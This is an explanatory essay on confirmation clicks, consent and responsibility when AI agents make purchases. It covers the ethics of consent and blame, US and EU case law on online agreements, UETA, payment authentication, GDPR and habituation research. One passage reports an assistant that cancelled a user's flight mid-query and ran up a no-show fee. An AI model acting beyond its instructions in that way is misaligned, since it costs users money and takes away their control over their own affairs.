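# Confirmation clicks, consent and responsibility when AI agents act

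## Confirmation, consent and the kinds of responsibility

At a confirmation step, a system stops and goes ahead only if a person approves, usually by clicking. Online shops ask for confirmation before payment, websites before their terms take effect, and operating systems before they erase files. The click is evidence of what the person decided, and it shifts some of the risk of a bad outcome onto them. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and take actions, such as buying, sending or deleting, until it has finished a task. Unlike these systems, it may make dozens of choices without asking the user about any of them, which makes it unclear what the user agreed to and who is responsible for the result.

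### A hotel booking

Suppose a user types one sentence to an agent: "Book me a hotel for the conference, under $600." The agent can see the user's calendar and has a saved payment card. A few minutes later it reports a booking: three nights for $540, non-refundable, on the wrong side of town from the venue. The user would never have picked this room. Yet the booking breaks no part of the instruction, which gave a purpose and a price and left the rest open. The location was a judgement call, meaning a choice inside the task that the instruction did not settle, and so was giving up a refund. (So was reading "$600" as the price of the whole stay and not of one night. There the agent happened to guess right.)

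If the same user had booked by hand, the hotel's website would have shown a final page with the hotel and its address, the dates, the total price and the cancellation terms above a confirmation button. The user might have clicked without reading any of it, but they would have had a chance to see the address and the word "non-refundable" and stop. Afterwards, there would be little doubt that the decision was theirs. When the agent made the booking, the software may well have clicked the button instead of the user.

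Products that could produce this case are already on sale. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, described an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, and PYMNTS's *AI Travel Agents Give Hotels a New Guest to Impress* (2026) described travellers who send agents to search, compare and book their stays. According to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), an assistant called Instinct cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query and incurred a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant. Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, asked who is responsible for the damage when a booking goes wrong. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, had already described nearly the same case, involving a non-refundable flight and a hotel in a high-risk neighbourhood. They also asked whether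 a user who cannot follow the agent's reasoning has consented to its choices at all.

### How an agent gets as far as paying

In a workshop, Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. The loop involves the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around the model.

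In the hotel case, the model receives the user's sentence and a list of tools. It writes a request to search for hotels on the conference dates. The harness runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. The model then writes a request for the next action, perhaps to open a listing, and later another to fill in the payment form. On each pass through this loop, the model makes a new choice based on the result of the last action. The environment determines what the model can access, in this case the calendar and the saved card.

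The harness stands between the model's request and the action, so it is the natural place for a confirmation step, a rule that holds certain requests until the user approves them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a rule in a system for scientific computing. Before a coding agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a job, the system can show the user the proposed action and wait for a yes or no. By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or submit any job. Anthropic likewise lets users mark each type of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. So when the hotel agent pays without asking, that is also the result of a decision, made either by the company when it chose the default or by the user who changed it.

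Judgement calls, on the other hand, are part of what agents are designed to make. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to be able to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in its surroundings, and handle under-specified instructions. A program that needed the user to settle the hotel's location, refund terms and room type in advance would not meet the last criterion. The Index also cites a scale of user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Someone who books by hand is an operator, someone whose agent stops before payment is an approver, and the user in the hotel case was an observer.

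### The five parts of a confirmation step

The final page of a hotel website serves several purposes, which are worth naming separately because an agent's designer can keep some and drop others.

*Disclosure* is the display of what is about to happen, such as the hotel, the dates, the price and the no-refund terms. The *pause* is the time before the person responds, when nothing happens and they can still change course freely. The *affirmative act* is the click, as opposed to silence or a failure to object. European data protection law likewise requires that people agree to the use of their personal data by "a clear affirmative act" (quoted in Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025, *Can AI be Consentful?*). The *record* is what remains afterwards, such as a stored order with the time and the terms displayed.

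The *consequence* of the click is that the system carries out the action and the person bears new risks. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers people take as fact, requires that a confirmed intent "map to exactly one effect" and that the system refuse a request it cannot support instead of improvising something close to it. A user who approves one room at $540 should get that room at that price. The paper considers this more pressing for actions than for answers, because a right figure can later replace a wrong one, but an executed action has already happened.

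In practice, a confirmation can have some of these parts without the others. A message reading "Booking this room in 30 seconds unless you cancel" provides disclosure and a pause but requires no affirmative act. A one-click purchase button requires the act but allows almost no pause. If the hotel agent only sends a receipt, the user gets a record after the booking has been made. Users seem to notice these differences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. It recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The hotel agent, for example, had permission to charge the card, but nobody had asked it to book that room.

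### What valid consent requires

Much of a click's value lies in the consent it expresses. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), defines valid consent as consent that "successfully releases someone from a duty". A company that runs an agent ordinarily has a duty not to spend its customers' money, and a customer's consent lifts that duty for a given purchase. The theory comes mostly from medical ethics, which commonly lists five conditions: the person is capable of deciding, acts voluntarily, receives the relevant information, understands it, and actually gives consent. When an adult makes a purchase, the difficult requirements are information, understanding, freedom to refuse, and that the consent is to something specific.

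Dougherty illustrates the need for information with a patient who signs a consent form for prostate removal. The physician has not mentioned that the operation causes sterility, which the patient is unwilling to accept. Although the signature is genuine, the physician cannot appeal to it to justify the operation. A booking page that hid its refund terms from a user who needed a refund would have the same defect, at much lower stakes. In another of Dougherty's examples, a person is not free to refuse because an officer threatens to imprison them, though they are innocent, unless they join a research study. Consent to a purchase requires at least a "No" option that works and carries no penalty.

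Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that people need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. Other philosophers say people must also understand the purposes, risks and alternatives. That stricter view would make much everyday consent invalid, since patients regularly misunderstand what their doctors have told them, and hotel guests probably do no better. Dougherty thinks some understanding of context is necessary, but is less sure that a person must always understand even the basic nature of the act, because people seem able to consent to a surprise. Similarly, a user who told the agent "anywhere will do, I don't mind" would seem to have agreed to the room across town without knowing about it.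 The user in the hotel case said nothing about location. They may not have cared, or they may have thought the point too obvious to mention, and the agent could have found out by asking before it paid.

That leaves the object of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's act under a certain description. The user agreed to "a hotel for the conference under $600". The room across town fits the description, and so do hundreds of other rooms. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that consent ordinarily has limits which make it meaningful: a particular purpose, a reasonable idea of the outcome, a way to withdraw. A single instruction to an agent stretches these limits because, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes, one high-level task may spawn cascades of smaller actions across several services. The difference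 between what a user agreed to and what the agent did in the user's name is the consent gap. (Pistilli and Trevelin use the same phrase for a different problem, the unforeseeable uses of personal data in AI training.)

### Four things called responsibility

The party responsible for a hotel booking could be the one that caused it, deserves blame for it, owes compensation, or has to explain it. These may be different parties.

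Causing an outcome is the least demanding kind of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. In the hotel booking case, the causes include a vague instruction, the model's choice among the listings, the company's decision to let the agent pay without asking, and the hotel's refusal to refund.

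Blame usually requires control and knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. On the usual view, John is blameworthy only if he was free to act otherwise, or at least had adequate control over what he did. He must also have been aware of what he was doing, why it was wrong and what might follow. Some accounts add that he must have been aware that he had an alternative. If he mistook the button for a light switch, his ignorance excuses him, unless it is his own fault because he ignored a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill".

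Some philosophers argue that John is to blame for ignoring the sign only if he knew at the time that ignoring it was wrong. This argument would excuse nearly everyone who clicks past a page of terms without thinking. Their opponents reply that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy is to blame even though the allergy never came to mind, which seems closer to how people judge one another. In the hotel case, neither the user nor the company fits the conditions for responsibility well. The user knew nothing about the room and had no chance to stop the payment. The company controlled whether the agent would ask, but knew nothing about this booking. Writers on the subject call this situation a responsibility gap.

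In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use "answerability" for the duty to explain, which is a lighter burden than blame. They distinguish two good replies to a demand for reasons. A person can justify the booking by denying that anything was wrong with it, for example because every hotel near the venue cost more than $600. Or they can excuse it by admitting that it was bad but rejecting the blame, for example because the listing gave a false address. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an agent to work owes such an answer even for harm that nobody could have foreseen, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. They are responding to the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks the duty lapses if the person had no opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against the act. Baum and colleagues' view is more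 convincing in the hotel case, since requiring approval before payment would have been an easy precaution. It is harder to accept for a harm that no available setting would have prevented.

Someone who did nothing wrong can still owe compensation. A company that promised to refund mistaken bookings would owe the $540 whether or not it was at fault. Baum and colleagues therefore treat who must pay as a separate question from who must answer for what happened.

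Suppose the agent had stopped and shown the hotel's name, the three nights, the $540 price and the non-refundable terms, and the user had approved, assuming that the hotel was near the venue. The user would very probably bear the loss, since a click of this kind usually binds in law. The other kinds of responsibility would change little. The click would be one more cause of the booking, but the model would still have selected the hotel. Only the company could find out why the agent chose a distant one, so the company would still have to explain. The user would be hardly more to blame than before, because the message left out the address. If the message had also said "nine miles from the venue", the user would begin to share the blame, like John when he walked past the sign.

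What the company showed before the click therefore matters as much as the click. Dougherty illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian is injured taking a shortcut through the site. Whether the pedestrian's choice shifts responsibility away from the officials depends on whether they had good reason to dig, limited the danger and publicised it. If the pedestrian took the shortcut because the officials failed to do these things, they cannot use that choice as a defence. The same reasoning protects a company whose page was clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent, what counts in many areas of life is whether a person had the opportunity to choose well, even if they neglected it.

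Some writers give a click, or even a general agreement, much more weight. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that agreeing to a service's terms transfers responsibility for safe use to the end user, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) considers an agent that mishears a command to phone someone. It assigns the largest share of responsibility to the agent and some to the user, who as "approver" failed to catch the mistake in time. The user's share is fair only if the user had something to check and time to check it, and the agent's share leaves open who will pay any damages. Both works also treat responsibility as a single quantity to transfer or divide. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, asked separately whether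 the victim, the user and the company deploying the AI had contributed to the harm, had done so intentionally, should have prevented it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. Jurors could answer "yes" to the last two questions for both a user who clicked past a clear warning and a company that built a careless agent, without either answer reducing the other.

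## What a confirmation click settles in law

Like ethics, the law gives a click more weight if the company first showed a clear page. Well before AI agents went on sale, courts and legislatures had worked out what a system must show a person, what the click then does, and who bears the loss when the screen doesn't meet that standard. The answers depend on whether the person is accepting a company's terms, ordering the wrong thing by mistake, placing an order in the EU, making a payment or sharing personal data. These rules assume a human is at the screen, so they fit less well when an agent makes the purchase.

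### Accepting a company's terms

In the United States, a click can serve as a signature. The law firm Proskauer, in an analysis of purchases by AI agents, traces this to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Federal law and New York's own statute have much the same effect. Under these laws, a party can't escape a contract merely because it is electronic, but ordinary contract law still determines whether the person agreed, and to which terms.

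Several leading cases on that question concern arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and often bar customers from suing as a group. Typically, a customer sues, the company points to such a clause in its online terms, and the customer replies that they never agreed to it. The company then has to prove that the customer agreed.

If the company cannot show that the customer actually knew about the terms, it has to pass a two-part test. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described the test in *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc* (2025). The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the customer must then do something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows assent. Judges apply both parts from the viewpoint of a reasonably prudent internet user, so what the particular customer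 noticed matters much less.

The judges also sorted online agreements by how users accept them. In a *clickwrap*, the user clicks a button or box next to a statement that clicking means acceptance, and courts routinely enforce these agreements. In a *scrollwrap*, the user must scroll through the full text before the button works. In a *browsewrap*, the terms are posted somewhere on the site and using the site counts as agreement, which courts consistently decline to enforce. The hard cases are *sign-in wraps*, where the user clicks a button for another purpose, such as creating an account, near a notice that doing so also accepts the linked terms.

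In *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to hold users to licence terms mentioned only below a "Download" button. Netscape, an early browser company, offered a free program called SmartDownload on a page with the button near the bottom of the screen. People who had clicked it alleged that the program secretly reported their downloads to Netscape, and the company asked for arbitration under its licence agreement. Users would see the mention of the licence only if they scrolled down, and reading the licence itself took two more clicks. The judges held that users have no reason to scroll down just because there is more page. They added that clicking "Download" does not signal agreement to any terms unless the offer makes that clear.

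The same users had also installed Netscape's browser, Communicator. Its installer displayed the licence in a scrollable window and stopped unless the user clicked "Yes", so they had expressly agreed to it. Netscape tried to rely on that agreement too, but the judges refused to apply it to SmartDownload, a different program that the licence did not mention. A valid click therefore settles only what the accompanying text covers, much as consent in ethics extends only to an act under a certain description.

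Fifteen years later, in *Meyer v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017), the same court, the Second Circuit, enforced terms that a user said he had never seen. Spencer Meyer had registered for Uber on a phone with a 5.1-inch screen, entered his card details and pressed a button marked "Register". He took ten rides and then sued over alleged price fixing. The judges found that he had agreed to arbitrate. The notice beginning "By creating an Uber account, you agree" was directly below the buttons, in dark print on white, with the link in blue and underlined. The whole screen was visible without scrolling and had little else on it. By contrast, an Amazon order page that had troubled the court a year earlier had between 15 and 25 links, text in at least four font sizes and six colours, and a notice that was not next to the order button.

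The judges in *Meyer* also reasoned that someone who, like Meyer, opens an account and stores a payment card expects a continuing relationship, and so has reason to expect terms. They accepted that many users will not read those terms, but called this "the choice the user makes". It did not matter that the click both created the account and accepted the terms. Nor did it matter that the notice referred to "creating" an account while the button was marked "Register", since the notice and button were so close together.

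Katherine Chabolla's case turned on a similar mismatch, with the opposite result. In January 2020 she bought a ClassPass subscription, which gives access to gyms and fitness classes, for $39 in the first month and $79 a month after that. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms and began again about a year later. She sued under California consumer law, and ClassPass asked for arbitration. She had passed through a landing page with no notice of the terms and then three screens that each had one. The Ninth Circuit judges examined the screens one at a time:

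- On the first screen, the notice was below a "Sign up with Facebook" button. A customer who was using an email address, as Chabolla was, would press "Continue" higher up and have no reason to read further. The notice was not conspicuous.
- On the second, the notice read "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use". But the only button was marked "Continue", and nothing told her that pressing it amounted to signing up.
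- On the third, the notice read "I agree to the Terms of Use", the button was marked "Redeem now", and a question about gift cards appeared between the payment fields and the notice. A customer might have thought that the button redeemed a gift card.

Two of the three judges concluded that Chabolla had not agreed to the terms. They refused to treat the screens together as sufficient notice, writing that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one", and noted that the site had advertised "no commitments". The third judge, Jay Bybee, dissented. Chabolla had seen three notices, clicked three times and typed in her card number, and in his view this was more than enough. He warned that the decision would force websites to abandon designs that the court had previously approved.

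Bybee is surely right that Chabolla knew she was buying something, but she may not have known that she was giving up the right to sue in court. The majority's standard is also easy to meet. ClassPass needed only a sentence such as "By clicking Continue, you agree to the Terms of Use" next to the Continue button.

The judges in all three cases applied California law, so differences between state laws cannot explain the results. The results differ mostly because the screens differed, and partly because some judges read them more strictly. The Second Circuit accepted a mismatch between notice and button that the Ninth Circuit might have rejected. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, the Ninth Circuit ruled the same way less than two months later in a case against the website JustAnswer, although one of its judges urged a "more sensical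 approach". *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements*, from IP & Media Law Updates, compares the two decisions with one from the Fourth Circuit and concludes that the look of the sign-up screen is likely to decide such cases.

The same company can win one case and lose another. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reported that a judge had sent another ClassPass customer, Blackburn, to arbitration. She had created her account in 2019 with her Facebook login, and on Chabolla's first screen the notice was just below the Facebook button. That might explain the different result, but the judge never identified which of Blackburn's three screens had formed the contract.

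If a screen is defective, the company cannot enforce its terms, but the sale may still stand. The Ninth Circuit decided only that Chabolla could challenge ClassPass's charges in court, not whether the charges were lawful. A valid click also has limited effects. Meyer's click changed who would hear his price-fixing claim against Uber but did not resolve the claim.

### Correcting a mistaken order

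A customer can also know which terms apply and still order the wrong thing. Suppose someone wants one $30 desk lamp but types 10 in the quantity box. The website has no review page, so pressing "Buy" places the order, charges $300 and starts shipping.

Section 10(2) of UETA lets an individual, such as this customer, avoid the legal effect of an order if they made an error in dealing with another party's "electronic agent" and the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The term "electronic agent" dates from the 1990s and covers quite simple software, including an ordinary ordering system that nobody supervises. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, the text in force in that state, follows the model law.

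After discovering the mistake, the customer must promptly tell the shop about it and say that they did not intend the order. They must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the shop prefers, following any reasonable instructions. Finally, they must not have used the goods or otherwise benefited from them. The customer who wanted one lamp should therefore send back all ten and order again, because using even one could forfeit the right. If they do all this, the shop has to give up the sale, even though it has already packed and shipped the lamps.

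Now suppose the shop adds a page reading "10 desk lamps, total $300", with buttons marked "Edit" and "Place order". The customer glances at it and clicks "Place order". Section 10(2) no longer applies, because the system gave the customer an opportunity to correct the error, even though the customer didn't use it. The customer can then rely only on the ordinary law of mistake and whatever returns policy the shop offers.

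Ordinary contract law gives the customer much less protection. When only one party has made a mistake, that party can sometimes escape the contract if the other had reason to know about it. An order for 1,000 lamps from a private address might alert the shop to a mistake, but ten lamps could be for a small office. Without a returns policy, the customer would probably have to pay $270 for nine lamps they did not want. Simply by providing a review page, the shop has shifted the cost of the typing error from itself to the buyer.

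The drafters of UETA did this deliberately, to give sellers an incentive to build safeguards. Their commentary suggests two: a "confirmation screen" that repeats what the customer entered, or a message that the customer must accept before the transaction is complete. An ordinary receipt would not be enough, because it arrives after the order has taken effect. The rule also makes economic sense, because only the buyer knows that the right number was one, and checking a page takes a few seconds. But that argument depends on buyers looking at the page, and section 10(2) requires only an "opportunity", with no standard for how prominent the quantity must be. A court might well refuse to count a page that hid the quantity.

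A seller cannot use its terms of service to remove the right to correct errors, because section 10 does not let the parties change this rule by agreement. Only individuals have this right, so a company that orders too many lamps has to rely on other law. The right is also hard to use for information. Someone who buys a market report by mistake and opens it has already received the benefit, and returning the file would not undo that.

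Section 10(2) covers only human errors. If the customer typed 1 and the shop's software changed it to 10, that would be a system error. The parties may have agreed on a security procedure for catching such changes, such as a code that checks whether the order arrived unaltered. If only one party followed the procedure, and the other would have caught the change by following it too, the party that followed it can avoid the altered order. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the law of mistake and the parties' contract. The new review page would not automatically make the customer pay for the software's error, though the shop could argue for payment if the customer clicked past a displayed "10".

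Section 14(2) of UETA covers how a contract forms between a person and an electronic agent, such as a seller's website that accepts orders no employee sees. Under the Massachusetts version, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the person's click is enough if they were free to refuse and knew, or had reason to know, that it would cause the system to complete the transaction. Neither side can object that no human at the company meant to accept. According to the drafters, the company's intention comes from its programming and use of the machine.

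"Reason to know" is a lower standard than the understanding that many philosophers require for valid consent. A customer who presses "Place order" while thinking about something else still forms a contract. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to other law, so the questions of notice and assent from *Specht*, *Meyer* and *Chabolla* apply to them.

The company also needs evidence that the click happened and that the right person made it. Uber could produce registration records and an engineer's statement about the screens Meyer would have seen. UETA's drafters expected proof to be the main difficulty when users are anonymous. Under UETA, a sender that prevents recipients from storing or printing an electronic document also cannot enforce it against them.

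### The EU order button

EU law relies less on a reasonable-user standard and more on the button's label. Article 8(2) of the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive applies when a consumer buys online and will have to pay. Directly before the order, the trader must clearly and prominently display the product's main characteristics, the total price and, where relevant, the contract's duration and the minimum period of the consumer's obligations. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, its label must be easy to read and contain only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. Without such a label, the contract or order does not bind the consumer.

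This is a much harsher penalty than ClassPass suffered. A trader that gets the button wrong loses the right to be paid under the contract, not just the benefit of its small print.

A dispute over a hotel booking raised the question of how literally to apply the rule. In July 2018, a German consumer used Booking.com to reserve four double rooms at a hotel, the Goldener Anker, for the following May and June. He clicked "I'll reserve", entered his details and his companions' names, and clicked "complete booking". He never arrived, and the hotel sued him when he did not pay a cancellation fee of €2,240. The local court in Bottrop doubted that the words "complete booking" made it clear he would have to pay, since people often use "booking" for a free reservation. But another German court had considered the whole ordering process, and under that approach the prices displayed earlier might have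 made the obligation to pay clear.

In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that only the words on the button count in deciding whether consumers have been told they are making a binding promise to pay. Consumers should not have to work this out from the surrounding pages. The judges saw no need to weigh this protection against business interests, because they thought changing a button's wording was hardly a burden. They left the German court to decide whether "complete booking" was clear enough in everyday German.

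Chabolla would have had an easier case under the EU rule, at least if the dispute had been about payment, because "Redeem now" does not obviously refer to paying. But the fix that the Ninth Circuit recommended would not satisfy the EU rule. A button marked "Continue" beside the sentence "By clicking Continue, you agree to pay €540" gives good notice by American standards, but nobody could learn from the word "Continue" alone that they had to pay. The EU test is cruder but more predictable. A trader can check its button in a minute, whereas even appeals judges disagreed about ClassPass's screens.

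The rule can also make one business bear a loss caused by another's design. Booking.com chose the words on its button, but the hotel relied on it to obtain a valid order and stood to lose €2,240 if those words were inadequate.

The Court of Justice of the European Union later extended the rule to payments that might never fall due, in *VT, UR v Conny GmbH* (2024). A German tenant whose rent exceeded the legal maximum used the website of Conny, a debt recovery company, to pursue his landlords. He ticked a box accepting Conny's terms, under which he would owe a third of a year's rent savings if the claim succeeded, and clicked an order button that did not mention payment. The landlords argued that Conny had no valid authority to act for him. The court held that a trader must make the duty to pay explicit even if it depends on a later event, and that the ticked box did not relieve Conny of its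 duty to label the button.

Oddly, the landlords were using a consumer protection rule to defeat a consumer's claim. The Court's press release, *Online orders* (2024), explains that the tenant could avoid that result by confirming the order, even though the defective order did not bind him. Consumers can therefore choose whether to keep such an order or treat it as void. According to ECC Netherlands' *Court of Justice*, Conny has since changed the wording on its button.

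Even a correct order click is often provisional. Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025) describes consumers' 14-day right to withdraw from distance contracts, which they must now also be able to exercise through a button. A customer who ordered ten lamps from an EU shop could ordinarily return them without having to show a mistake. The right does not cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the order button may be a consumer's last chance to avoid a non-refundable room in the wrong part of town.

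### Approving a payment

Placing an order and paying for it are separate legal acts, even if one click does both. The order creates a debt to the seller. By approving the payment, the customer instructs a bank or card company to move the money. The customer may have a claim against the bank even when the seller owes them nothing.

Under UK law, as Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with their payment provider, usually by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint or face scan. Once the payer has done so, the payment ordinarily stands, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the form. In the hotel case, a user who scanned a fingerprint to approve the agent's $540 payment would find it hard to persuade the bank later that they had not authorised it.

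If a customer denies approving a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the customer properly and carried out the payment correctly. It must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show that the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. Customers must take reasonable care of their PINs and passwords, and Coyle cites ombudsman decisions in which giving someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN could make the resulting payments authorised. The provider is therefore responsible for the record behind the click, but a customer who lets others make the click can lose the right to a refund.

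For many electronic payments, UK and EU law also require *strong customer authentication*. The payer has to provide at least two independent proofs of identity from different categories: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). Coyle writes that the provider generally has to refund the customer if it skipped this check when the law required it.

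Two proofs of identity would show who approved a payment, but they would not show what that person approved. A thief could wait for a genuine approval and then change the account number. The technical standards that accompany the EU's payment law address this for online payments with a rule known as *dynamic linking*, which the UK also adopted. It works as follows:

1. The payer sees the amount and the name of the payee before approving.
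2. The payer's approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and that payee.
3. The bank checks the code against the payment it is about to make.
4. If either the amount or the payee has changed, the code is invalid and the payment fails.

A guest who approves a payment of £540 to a particular hotel has therefore not approved £640 to the same hotel, or £540 to anyone else. Software checks the payment against the approved amount and payee before any money moves, whereas in the other settings a court has to decide afterwards whether what the screen showed matched the act.

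However, the code contains nothing about the room. If the hotel's page showed the wrong dates, or the guest overlooked the words "non-refundable", the amount and payee would still match and the bank would pay. Whether the guest could recover the money would depend on the contract with the hotel. The standards also exempt some payments, such as small payments, payments to payees that the customer has listed as trusted, and a series of identical payments to the same payee. In those cases the customer may see no approval screen.

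A customer can sometimes be reimbursed even when the code matches. In *authorised push payment fraud*, a criminal tricks someone into approving a transfer, perhaps by posing as their builder. The victim sees the right amount and the payee's name and approves both, so the payment is formally authorised. Coyle explains that UK policy still provides for reimbursement because the customer would not have made the payment without the deception.

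The method of payment affects who is out of pocket during a dispute. When a customer disputes a credit card charge, the card company commonly suspends or reverses it while it investigates. With a debit card or bank transfer, the money has already left the customer's account, and they have to seek a refund through a chargeback scheme, a complaint or a contract claim. If two guests confirm the same £540 booking and both dispute it because the room is bad, the one who paid by debit card could be without the money for the next month while the one who paid by credit card is not.

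### Agreeing to the use of personal data

A click that permits the use of personal data shifts much less risk to the person. Suppose the hotel agent asks to read the user's calendar to find the conference dates, and the user clicks "Allow". Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for using someone's data, and consent is one of several.

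Under the GDPR, this consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company must identify itself, say why it wants the data, and keep the request separate from other matters, such as its general terms. A pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Meyer's click on "Register" was enough to make him arbitrate, but it might well fail these conditions if Uber relied on it as consent to some unrelated use of his data.

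The click permits the company to read the calendar for the stated purpose, but the company remains accountable for everything it does with the data. It must collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure, delete it when the purpose no longer requires it, and be able to demonstrate all this. If a careless employee exposes the calendar online, the user's click on "Allow" is no defence, and the user may be entitled to compensation. The click also does not permit the company to sell the calendar to advertisers, because that is a different purpose.

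The user can also withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal ends the permission for the future but does not make the earlier use unlawful. If the consent was invalid, for example because the box was already ticked, the company never had permission, and it broke the law unless it had another legal basis.

The GDPR shows that a click can have legal effect without making the user responsible for what follows. An order click creates a debt because the customer promises to pay for the goods. A user who clicks to share a calendar promises nothing, and only the company controls how well it protects the data.

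The following table compares what these clicks move and what they leave with the company.

| Click | What it moves | What it leaves with the company | If the step is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms (US) | The customer takes on the terms, read or unread, such as a duty to arbitrate | Proof of notice and assent; liability for any underlying wrong, unless valid terms limit it | The terms do not bind the customer, but the sale may stand |
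| Confirming an order on a review page (UETA) | The customer usually bears the cost of their own typing error | The risk of mistakes it had reason to notice | With no chance to correct the error, the customer can undo the order by acting promptly and returning the goods unused |
| Pressing the order button (EU) | The consumer takes on the duty to pay | The duty to supply what it described; often the risk of withdrawal within 14 days | The order does not bind the consumer, who may still confirm it |
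| Approving a payment (UK) | The customer ordinarily bears a payment of that amount to that payee | For the payment provider: proof of authentication, and refunds of unauthorised payments | The provider generally has to refund the customer |
| Consenting to data use (GDPR) | The company gains permission for a stated purpose | Accountability for lawful and secure use; proof of consent | The company has no permission and needs another legal basis |

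## How much attention stands behind a click, and who is blamed

Most of these legal rules let a company rely on a click without proving that the customer paid attention. Since the 1980s, researchers have used experiments to study how often a click reflects an actual decision.

### Early research on confirmations

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman raised the problem in 1983, when a confirmation was often just a line of text asking whether the user really wanted to delete a file. His paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* deals with slips, errors in which a person has the right intention but gets a different result. Norman argued that people confirm the action they meant and pay little attention to the object it will affect.

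Suppose someone wants to delete an old draft but has selected the final version by mistake. A box appears with the question "Delete this file?" They answer yes, because the question is about deleting, which is the part of the command they got right. Adding the file's name to the question helps only if they read it, and they have little reason to, because they believe they picked the right file.

UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes a related error from Norman's work, the capture slip, in which a well-practised sequence of actions replaces a similar one. For example, someone edits a document for an hour, clicks to close it, and absent-mindedly answers "Yes" when the program asks whether to close without saving. People learn these sequences through repetition, so a prompt that appears often is more likely to get an automatic answer. The fall in attention as a prompt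 recurs is called habituation.

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, looked for habituation in a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Each user saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog (a 2 × 2 × 3 design), with variations in features such as the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons. Users were less likely to agree when the request was polite, although social psychology had suggested the opposite, and when the buttons presented the choice as voluntary. They were most willing to accept when the dialog looked like the software licences people must accept before installing a program.

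Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of dialogs with no real alternative had trained people to accept any similar dialog. They used response times and visits to the help page to tell habitual answers from considered ones. The participants had installed a privacy tool, so they presumably cared more than most people about what they consented to, which makes the result more striking.

*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports later field experiments on cookie notices, involving 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. Visitors responded more often to a notice in the lower left of the screen, and highlighting or preselecting an option strongly affected what they chose. Someone with a settled view about online tracking would not change it because one button was highlighted.

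### Browser warnings

Warnings about dangerous websites had a better record. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded 25,405,944 warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, using data from people who shared usage statistics with the makers of Firefox and Chrome. Each warning interrupted the user, who could leave or click through to the site. The table gives the percentage that users clicked through.

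| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

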